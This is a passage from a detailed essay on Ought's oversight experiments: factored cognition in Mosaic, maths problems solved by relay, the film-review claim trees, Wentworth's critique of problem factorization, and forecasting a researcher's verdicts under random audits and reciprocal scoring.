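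By far the best predictor was the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part. This makes the 2018 decision to remove most users' fast judgements look even more damaging. The 58% may not carry over to those judgements, because a survey answer from four weeks earlier differs from a 30-second guess about a claim that the person then researches. But if Alice's views are mostly specific to the question, her first guess probably contains information that no general description of her would supply.

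*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about predicting people's personality questionnaire results from text they had written. Many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, so their low average error did not show that they had captured the individual. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

Another approach gives the model a person's behaviour instead of a description. Binz and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Each training example contained one participant's complete session (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026), so the model could use that person's earlier choices to predict the next one. Centaur predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models across a range of tasks, including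 some outside its training data, according to the summary in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026).

This is stronger evidence that models can predict people, but it concerns a different kind of judgement. The data contain nearly 180 choices per participant on average, which suggests that most took seconds. Pirolli (2025) criticised Centaur in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This matters even if the only goal is to predict slow judgements, because a model that has learned patterns of choice without the reasoning behind them has less basis for predicting answers to unfamiliar kinds of question. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants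 in familiar experiments, but that larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments. Success on new people is therefore weak evidence of success on new kinds of question.

### Has anyone repeated the fast and slow design?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Fermi and Politifact study with modern language models. Other researchers have asked human forecasters to predict an evaluator's verdict, or combined cheap and slow labels statistically, but neither approach predicts a particular person's final judgement from their initial one.

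The closest experiment is in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues, 2025), which asked 60 people to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise, on a six-point scale from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". In the fast phase, participants read the premise, solved a riddle as a distraction, and then saw the conclusion with a short time limit that adjusted to their pace. In the slow phase, the same people saw the premise and conclusion together, had two minutes, and wrote down their reasoning. The experiment collected 30 fast and 30 slow answers to each of 45 questions, giving 1,350 matched pairs, which is fewer than in the Fermi data but with far more people per question.

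In one type of question, the description of a suspect did not fit the crime, and participants had to say whether the suspect was guilty. Many moved from "more likely to be true" to "more likely to be false" when they had time to think. When the suspect did seem to fit, most kept their first answer. In the fast phase, people had less time and also had to remember the premise while a riddle distracted them, so some of the change may be due to memory.

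Nighojkar and colleagues then tried to predict the distribution of answers to each question, separately for the fast and slow phases. Language models predicted the most common answer about equally well in both. They came closer to the full distribution when the team prompted them with ten different personalities and adjusted the weight of each. But the team did not tell the models whether to imitate a hurried person or a careful one, and in the personality prompts it always asked for the first answer that came to mind. The team noticed that fast answers were strongly related to slow ones but left predicting one from the other for future work, although it already had the data.

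Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, studied a much slower process. At America in One Room, a 2019 event, 526 registered voters deliberated about policy and were surveyed before and after. Wali and Tayyab had five language models simulate these voters from their demographic profiles and give opinions before and after seeing balanced briefing material. On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50 points. Those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

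A control condition makes the simulated changes even harder to interpret. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopaedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters became 0.75 points less hostile with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. That is more than three times the change that deliberation produced in the real voters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real voters had met and talked, while the models in the main experiment only read. The models were also given only 13 demographic facts about each voter, and most of them answered for only 100 of the 526 voters. Still, a model that gives plausible opinions for a group can clearly be wrong about how those opinions change, and predicting slow judgements from fast ones requires predicting that change.

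The practical need to predict slow judgements has become more pressing because companies now train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that immediate ratings may put too much weight on surface qualities such as fluency, and too little on consequences that users discover only later. Immediate ratings of an attractive but inaccurate lecture have the same problem.

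A first repeat would not need new participants, because Ought still hosts the Fermi and Politifact responses in a public repository, along with the code for the original models. Someone could give a current language model the question and a user's fast judgement, ask it to predict that user's slow judgement, and compare its error with the error from using the fast judgement as the prediction. The questions have been public since 2018, so the model's training data may include them and the Politifact verdicts. The repository also has a script that generates new Fermi questions, which would avoid this problem, but people would have to answer them first.

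## 2018–2020: dividing one judgement among people who each see a part

In the Fermi and Politifact study, one person did all the thinking behind each slow judgement. Ought spent the next two years dividing the thinking among many people, who each did a small part and didn't have to see the whole. Ought wanted to test factored cognition, the hypothesis on which Christiano's amplification scheme depends.

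Ordinary teamwork is not quite a test of factored cognition, because team members share context. People who design part of a car know that it is for a car, and they talk to the people designing the other parts. In the strict version of factored cognition, someone might solve an equation without knowing that it came from a physics problem. Contributors are isolated in this way because a model can learn to imitate a contribution only if the record contains everything the contributor was working from. Nobody may therefore carry unrecorded knowledge from one step to the next.

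### Mosaic and the cost of isolation

Ought built a web app called Mosaic to organise the work. A user opens a workspace containing one question and can answer it, make notes or write subquestions. Each subquestion opens a workspace for somebody else. The questions form a tree, and answers pass back up the tree to the original question. Users can also pass on pointers, which are references to longer texts, so someone can delegate a question about a novel without reading the novel or copying it into the question.

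By July 2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with a single user building each tree. That user knew why each subquestion mattered, but someone working on a subquestion in isolation would not. Ought wanted to find out how much harder the work becomes when several people share a tree.

In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, and they usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace and held back each question until its subquestions had answers.

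A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought believed that the participants could have solved many or all of them with more time, but did not test this. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

The sessions did change how Ought ran its experiments. The 90-second limit left people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", users with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. This left more time for the parts of the tree where dividing the problem might fail.

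A slowdown of this size would not rule out the method for AI systems, which can work faster than people and in greater numbers. How the slowdown grows with the difficulty of the question matters more. Enough cheap labour could make up for it if a group took the same multiple of one person's time on hard questions as on easy ones, but no realistic amount would be enough if that multiple rose steeply with difficulty. Seven one-hour sessions, six of them on the same kind of question, could not show which is the case.

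In principle, a tree of tiny steps can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. He used a question-answering program that stored and reused human actions. After he had evaluated two small expressions, the program could evaluate every other one without him. But Elkins already knew the procedure when he divided it into steps. People who see only fragments of a problem must also discover a procedure that will solve it, and his demonstration doesn't show whether they can.

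### Solving maths problems by relay

Ought also tried a looser arrangement, in which people worked on a problem one after another. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans described it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

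Each player had ten minutes to work on the puzzle, with a shared document for notes and a code editor. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when somebody produced the right answer, which the website could check automatically. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone.

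Ought counted 98 users, who made 281 attempts at 40 problems over a total of about 47 hours. They solved four. The low success rate may not be due to the relay format. Each problem received an average of seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, and many of the puzzles could have taken one person that long. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and there was no control group of solo players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

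On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built quickly on one another's work and had the answer after three attempts. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. One line of its code stayed wrong to the end because the program had grown too complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. Ought noted that when the other players are strangers, it is hard to be confident that none of the earlier ones introduced a bug.

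The main difficulty was handing work over to the next player. One player later recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten-minute turn to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job that required no understanding of the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players who spent part of their turn simplifying the notes, writing tests or listing next steps seemed to help those who came after them. But people usually needed several attempts to learn that the chain did better when they tried to achieve less themselves.

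Relay is only a partial test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole puzzle and did not have to divide it into independent parts. It tested whether a series of people with ten minutes each could replace one person who had an hour, and inexperienced players mostly could not.

### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought began asking participants to break up the job of deciding which of two answers was better, which is factored evaluation. Until then, most participants had broken up a question in order to answer it, which Ought calls factored generation. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant would now decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request for such a list.

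Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Experts, and eventually AI systems, can already produce good answers to many questions without dividing them up, so it would be wasteful to rebuild that ability from small steps. A solution is also often easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku. Finally, a judgement about which of two answers is better can serve directly as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration gives a model something to copy but no score for an imperfect copy.

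Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from June 2019, illustrates the idea with someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says yes because the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. The patient cannot judge between them, but could judge between two answers to a simpler question, such as which factors people mention in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. Reading the posts would be enough to do this. The answer then helps the patient work out which factors to consider, and so whether to have the surgery.

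To test the scheme, Ought needed experts who knew more than the judge, so it used texts that the judge could not read in full. In one game, the judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge received both experts' answers and could ask questions in turn. The process stopped only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything. The malicious expert could give false answers, but neither expert could misquote the review or misstate where a quotation appeared in it.

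These trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and yield to each other everywhere else. This made the game similar to debate, which also follows a single line of argument.

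Ought had hoped that players who wanted to win would find good ways of dividing a question, but they mostly found tricks suited to the rules of the game and to album reviews. Ought concluded that good strategies needed concentrated work by a few people, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably. One of the proposed strategies, from William Saunders, was to make the experts write out their complete argument before people checked the pieces, and Ought's next experiment took this form.

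### The film-review experiment

In January 2020, Saunders and colleagues at Ought published the results as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example is that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true. This case, called a claim tree, consisted of a few subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review.

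A second expert also read the review and challenged each part of the tree, but could only use further quotations, with no added explanation. These quotations could show that the review did not support a claim, or that the first expert had quoted something out of context.

Ought prepared three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, no judge was supposed to see the whole argument. Some judges assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely this made the root claim. Others saw a single subclaim, with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A review might run to 5,000 characters, so each judge saw at most a small fraction of it. In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

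Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions of these trees had 207 steps in total, an average of 4.2 per tree. At least four people judged each step.

The method accepted a root claim only if the judges considered every step in its tree likely to be valid. To decide whether a step passed, Ought took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates of the probability that it was valid and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges estimate 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold.

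Ought cared most about precision, because it considered the acceptance of a false claim worse than the rejection of a true one. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. These are the results:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
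| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, apparently because they include two trees that lacked enough judgements at depth 2.)

The results appear to improve steadily with depth, but Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. The depth-0 column gives an idea of how much this inflates the results. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When forced to choose, they judged only 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The fitted rule still had perfect precision, because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Its accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

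Other settings at depth 2 gave quite different results. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, accuracy was 0.67 and precision 0.90. With the 25th percentile and 50%, accuracy was 0.59 and precision 0.60. With the median and 75%, accuracy was only 0.55. Few combinations gave both high precision and high accuracy, so an experimenter who had fixed the settings in advance would probably have missed them.

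Ought also did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. Depth 1 produced 33 correct verdicts out of 51 (0.65), and depth 2 produced 34 out of 49 (0.69). With so few trees, the margin of error on either figure is about 13 percentage points, before any allowance for the fitting. Depth-2 judges of the root claim also had an advantage, because they could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations. Ought said that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly.

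There is better evidence that the judges' estimates contained some information. If each step gets the 25th percentile of its estimates, and each tree gets the score of its weakest step, nine of the 25 false claims score below 25%, but only one of the 24 true claims does. So judges who saw only fragments could recognise some bad arguments, but they missed most of them at that threshold and disagreed widely about nearly every step.

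The way Ought produced the claims also limits what the experiment can establish. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and the same person wrote both the claim and the argument for it, after being told to choose claims suited to a depth-2 tree. Ought thought the mixed results showed that it had not happened to choose an especially convenient set of claims, but it recommended choosing claims independently in future. The steps were also not fully isolated from each other, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said that earlier steps had influenced them.

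### Missing evidence and missing context

Ought reviewed each mistaken verdict the method gave with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed twelve true claims that the method rejected and nine false claims that the method accepted, though the precision Ought reported for this setting implies eight false claims were accepted.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. In one case, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims shows that the reviewer's excitement had anything to do with the politics, though together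 they seem to support the root claim. The reviewer was actually glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

Judges had to notice that something was missing from the review. The second expert could not point this out with a quotation, because reviewers don't write that they had no other reason to be pleased. Ought suggested letting the rebuttal make its own claims, supported by quotations. This would probably help with the Chinese film, where the objection takes one sentence, but somebody would then have to judge the rebuttal, which would make the tree larger.

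A different problem arises when the necessary context doesn't fit in a short quotation. One false claim said that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described a film about "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Various remarks in the review suggested that the characters were older, including a mention of a college graduate, but these were hard to condense into 200 characters. Given the whole review, the probability of the claim is below 10%, but given only the quotations, it might be above 60%.

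The same limitation affected true claims. In six of the twelve false rejections, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One film review described a decent woman who puts up with a racist in the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph leaves a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to convey such things better, and they might. But if the impression comes from reading the sentences together, cutting the paragraph into more pieces may not restore it.

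Many of the other errors came from mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims, subclaims and quotations. Such mistakes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false rejections. A second person could catch them before the judges saw the tree, so these failures are weaker evidence against factored evaluation than the cases where everyone did their job properly and the argument still did not fit into the pieces.

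### What one weak step costs, and what pooling repairs

Every step must pass because an argument with a broken step does not prove its conclusion. But when judges make mistakes, this rule can reject sound arguments for true claims. Suppose a true claim rests on four sound steps, and the judges accept each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The whole tree passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the method rejects about a third of such arguments.

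Ought hoped to eventually use depth-5 trees to check harder claims about longer texts. If every claim above the lowest level rests on three others, a depth-2 tree has four steps and a depth-5 tree has 121. If judges still accepted 90% of sound steps, a sound depth-5 tree would pass about three times in a million. Judges would have to accept more than 99.9% of sound steps for it to pass 90% of the time.

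The same mistakes make the method look better at rejecting false claims. If one step out of four is faulty and judges catch it 60% of the time, the tree fails about 71% of the time, because judges sometimes wrongly reject one of the three sound steps. Some of the precision in the film-review experiment may come from these wrongful rejections, since a method that rejects most arguments will also reject most bad ones.

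Language models have the same problem with long chains of steps. A blog post from EleutherAI, a research group, describes a test of GPT-3, a 2020 model, on arithmetic with nested brackets. When GPT-3 worked through the expressions in stages, its accuracy was 66% at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it had to give the answer at once, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. Dividing the work made GPT-3 much more accurate at every level, even though its errors accumulated. These percentages don't indicate what current models can do, but they show that a drop in accuracy with depth is not by itself an argument against dividing a problem, since the fair comparison is with the same worker attempting the whole problem at once.

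Pooling several people's judgements, which Ought calls ensembling, can correct independent mistakes with moderate extra work. If five people judge each step and the majority decides, 90% reliability per person becomes 99% per step, and the four-step tree passes about 97% of the time. For the 121-step tree, nine judges per step would bring the pass rate back to about 90%. That requires 1,089 judgements for a single claim, which is a lot of work for people but not for software.

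Pooling judges' estimates does not correct a mistake that most of them make. Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they assessed, and their average estimates were above 50% on most steps, including steps whose claims the experts considered false.

A low percentile is a partial remedy, because it lets one sceptical judge overrule the rest. The 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is close to the lowest. At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, the method accepted twelve true claims and at least eight false ones. At the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, it accepted ten true claims and one false one. Apparently somebody often noticed the problem but was outvoted, though this needs confirmation on new trees because Ought picked the second setting for its good results. The rule also becomes stricter with every judge added, because any judge might give a stray low estimate.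 Ought did not hold the number of judges constant, so the test was stricter for some trees than for others.

No method of combining judgements will reveal a problem that none of the judges noticed. The only remedy is to change what the judges see, for example by showing them a rebuttal that describes what the evidence lacks.

### Can hard problems be factored?

In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published the sharpest criticism of this research, *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. It attracted more comments than any other post listed on LessWrong's *Ought* page. Wentworth warned readers that he was expressing a one-sided intuition rather than his considered view.

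Wentworth calls HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that real bureaucrats are mostly decent people trying to help, but their organisations are still incompetent because it is hard to coordinate people and pass information between them. He thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly companies divide intellectual problems. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. Owners and lawyers have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but nobody has found a good general solution.

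Wentworth regarded the relay experiment as confirmation. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account. But that account draws no firm conclusion, and it includes the Prize Strings chain, in which players did build on earlier work. He did not discuss the film-review experiment, which is the closer test of factored evaluation.

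Some of the replies supported him. One engineer wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The engineer added that the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody will find unless one person understands both the laser and the algorithm. On this view, replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

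Others said that groups obviously achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth agreed but thought this missed the point. A hundred people can match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, but factored cognition requires that nobody does a large part of it. He also accepted that many problems can be divided, as they are on assembly lines. But he worried that a strategy for making AI safe has to divide every problem it is applied to, and that a single problem that cannot be divided could make it fail.

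Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, objected that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to members' differing interests, whereas copies of one person would share the same goal. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side but still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that prices are useful even among people who want the same thing, because they convey how much something costs somebody else. The disagreement largely depends on how much of the trouble comes from conflicting interests and how much from lack of information, and neither of them had a measurement of this.

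Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described two more differences between a bureaucracy and a tree of AI copies. First, teaching an elaborate working procedure to a thousand employees takes a thousand times the effort of teaching one, but a single model has to learn it only once. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depends on it, people should be testing such procedures now. Second, the tree could be far larger. If each copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend a failing idea by supposing that things will change at some enormous size.

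Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone had played. He expected a relay to need more than 50 times as long as he would on a puzzle that took him hours, and he thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible. A critic and a defender of factored cognition both expected roughly what happened, so the outcome should not have changed either one's view much.

Another defence, made in an earlier exchange, was that small human trials cannot refute a claim about very large trees. A few dozen people working a few minutes at a time should not be expected to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they have not read. Ought had planned from early on to reach larger trees by storing and reusing common steps and automating others. On this account, it chose tests that could help show the method was safe to build on if they succeeded, but would not show that it could not work if they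 failed.

That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but if a failure at small scale counts for little, the hypothesis has so far gone unrefuted because nobody has tested it properly. The small trials also measured things that larger trees do not automatically improve, such as how often judges fail to notice that evidence is missing. Supporters need a reason to expect that, as the tree grows, these errors will become less common or judges elsewhere in the tree will catch them.

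The dispute is also partly about the size of each person's piece. Shah said he would have been considerably more optimistic about relay if each person had 30 minutes instead of ten. Factored cognition is a bold claim when contributors have 90 seconds each, but with a month each it begins to resemble ordinary science. Evidence against one version is only weak evidence against the other, so experimenters should vary the time or the reading allowance to find where division starts to fail.

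Measuring how accuracy changes with depth would be more informative than finding success or failure at any one depth. Experimenters could use claims chosen by people who do not build the trees, fix the thresholds in advance, give every judge the same amount to read, and measure accuracy from depth 1 to depth 5. This would need many more trees. If the true difference between two depths were as small as the one Ought observed, an experiment with separate trees at each depth would need about 1,500 per depth to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing the same trees at every depth might reduce that number, and a method worth using should produce a larger difference, which would be easier to detect.

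Wentworth's analogy with bureaucracies would be much weaker if accuracy rose with depth and the effort required grew no faster than it does for one person working alone. The analogy would be stronger if accuracy stayed flat even after pooling answers had removed independent mistakes, because the remaining errors would then come from the division itself. The best evidence for his claim that some problems resist division would be questions that one person can reliably answer in a day but that practised teams cannot answer in short, isolated turns, even with far more total time. The relay could not test this because it had no experienced teams and no control group of people working alone.

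Large trees no longer require thousands of volunteers, because software can run many copies of a language model. OpenAI, for example, has used models to summarise whole books part by part. A trial with models would address the objection about scale, but it would measure how well models divide problems, and people may do this better or worse.

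## From 2019: forecasting what a careful evaluator will conclude

Ought tried to replace one careful judge with many people who each saw a fragment of the problem. Another way to save a careful judge's time is to have many people or models forecast what the judge would conclude about each claim on a long list. The judge then investigates a few randomly chosen claims in full, and the organisers pay the forecasters according to how well they predicted those verdicts. For every other claim, the combined forecast replaces the judge's verdict.

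### Why the audit has to be random

Suppose an evaluator has time to investigate 5 claims out of 100. If the forecasters know which 5, they will work on those and guess the rest. If they don't know, every claim has the same 5% chance of affecting their pay, so they have a reason to forecast all 100 carefully.

If an evaluator picks claims that look interesting or quick to check, her sample will differ from the rest of the list, even if she keeps her choices secret. The forecasters' accuracy on that sample is then a poor guide to their accuracy on the other claims. Forecasters who know her tastes may also guess which claims she will pick.

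A longer list of claims needs a larger prize fund, though it takes no more of the evaluator's time. If she judges 5 claims out of 100, a payment of up to $20 per judged claim is worth up to $1 per listed claim. If the list grows to 1,000 and she still judges five, the organisers must offer up to $200 per judged claim to keep the same incentive, and luck plays a bigger part in who gets paid.

Forecasters also need a reason to report what they believe. A "proper" scoring rule, such as mean squared error or the logarithmic score, gives them one. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes a claim will pass with probability q, but says p, expects a score of q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who believes 70% expects −0.88 if she says 70% and −1.35 if she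 says 95%. A random audit multiplies the expected payment for every possible answer by the same number, so the honest answer still has the highest expected payment.

Prizes for the top few forecasters can undo this. When five people out of 400 win, someone who makes cautious, accurate forecasts will probably finish in the upper middle and earn nothing, while someone who exaggerates has some chance of coming first.

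### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a two-part report from December 2019, describes a trial of the scheme with a real evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand. She is an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she assesses a book by investigating some of its claims. The organisers borrowed the word "amplification" from Christiano, but they had the practical aim of finding out whether other people could do part of a trusted researcher's work.

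*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She rated the importance of each claim from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate. Each estimate was a distribution, between 0% and 100%, over the probability she expected to give the claim after another ten hours of research.

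The forecasters predicted the distribution Van Nostrand would give after about 45 minutes of research per claim. The main group was 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments, some with excellent records. Van Nostrand then drew eight of the ten claims at random and divided six hours among them. She could read the sources and calculations that forecasters had posted, but the organisers first removed any probabilities and opinions. After settling on an answer, she could read everything they had posted and revise her answer, but she never revised one. To check her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organisers found her highly consistent.

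The average of the main group's forecasts had a log score of about −0.5, roughly the score for assigning a 70% probability to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for assigning 5% to an event that happens. The organisers warned that these comparisons are only a rough guide, because scoring a whole distribution is more complicated than scoring a yes-or-no forecast.

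The forecasters probably knew less about economic history than the gap suggests. The logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow distribution that misses, and averaging several people's distributions makes the result wider. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, and the organisers thought that added uncertainty might account for much of it. Their other explanations were that the first person to forecast was often one of the best, and that later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

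The predictions of a second group, recruited later from an online platform for paid tasks, were about as bad as the three-minute estimates. They were worse on one measure, giving less probability to Van Nostrand's eventual average than she had at the start. But this group spent less effort and did not know whose judgement they were predicting, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to skill.

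The organisers estimated that a combined forecast from the main group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting their own time. They reported a benefit-cost ratio of 72% or 73%, which implies that the forecasts provided nearly nine-tenths as much information as her research. At that price, the method makes sense only when the evaluator has no more hours available. Stopping after two or three forecasts per claim, for example, could make it cheaper.

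The scheme is supposed to save labour by having the evaluator judge only a small share of the claims, and the trial barely tested this. Van Nostrand judged eight claims out of ten, whereas the organisers hoped eventually to have her judge ten or fewer out of every hundred. Forecasters who work hard when each claim has an 80% chance of being scored may not do so when the chance is 5%.

The organisers called the project an exploration rather than an experiment and listed several other weaknesses. Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' sources, so the forecasters may have steered her towards the conclusions they had predicted. To measure this effect, the organisers proposed repeating the exercise on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments. Paying people for beating the average forecast also discouraged cooperation, because anyone who shared a useful tip made the average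 harder to beat.

A high average score can also hide the most serious failures. In the organisers' example, forecasters predicting which start-ups a venture capitalist will fund say "no" every time. They are right in 99 cases out of 100, but they miss the one investment that would have paid for all the others.

An accurate prediction of Van Nostrand's conclusions will include any mistakes she makes, so the organisers suggested also asking forecasters what they themselves believed. A forecaster who predicts her conclusions accurately but disagrees with them may know something she doesn't.

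### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions have answers that no evaluator can ever observe, such as how many people would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy the government did not adopt. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing good forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the median of the other group. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, each person can best predict that group's median by doing the same.

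The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the stable Schelling point, the answer people converge on when they want to match each other without talking. Other answers can be stable too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same figure, only the third outcome is stable.

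Private knowledge is also a problem. To score well, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommended large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. They also suggested anonymity and more than two teams to deter collusion between friends in different groups.

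Their first study tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate on questions that do have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including vaccinations in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers told one group that the five forecasters closest to the truth would each win $100. They told a second group that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group's prizes depended on a lottery.

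The researchers scored each person by squared error, in units of the control group's standard deviation, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.34 in the control group, −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the truth and −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the truth (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

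That is encouraging, but it does not show that the two methods are equally good. Using the mean rather than the median, rewarding the truth improved the main measure by 0.18 and rewarding agreement improved it by 0.12. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.14, so rewarding agreement could lose most of the benefit without it showing in these results. People rewarded for agreement also knew they were trying to match proven experts, not ordinary participants like themselves, so they had little reason to expect a lazy answer.

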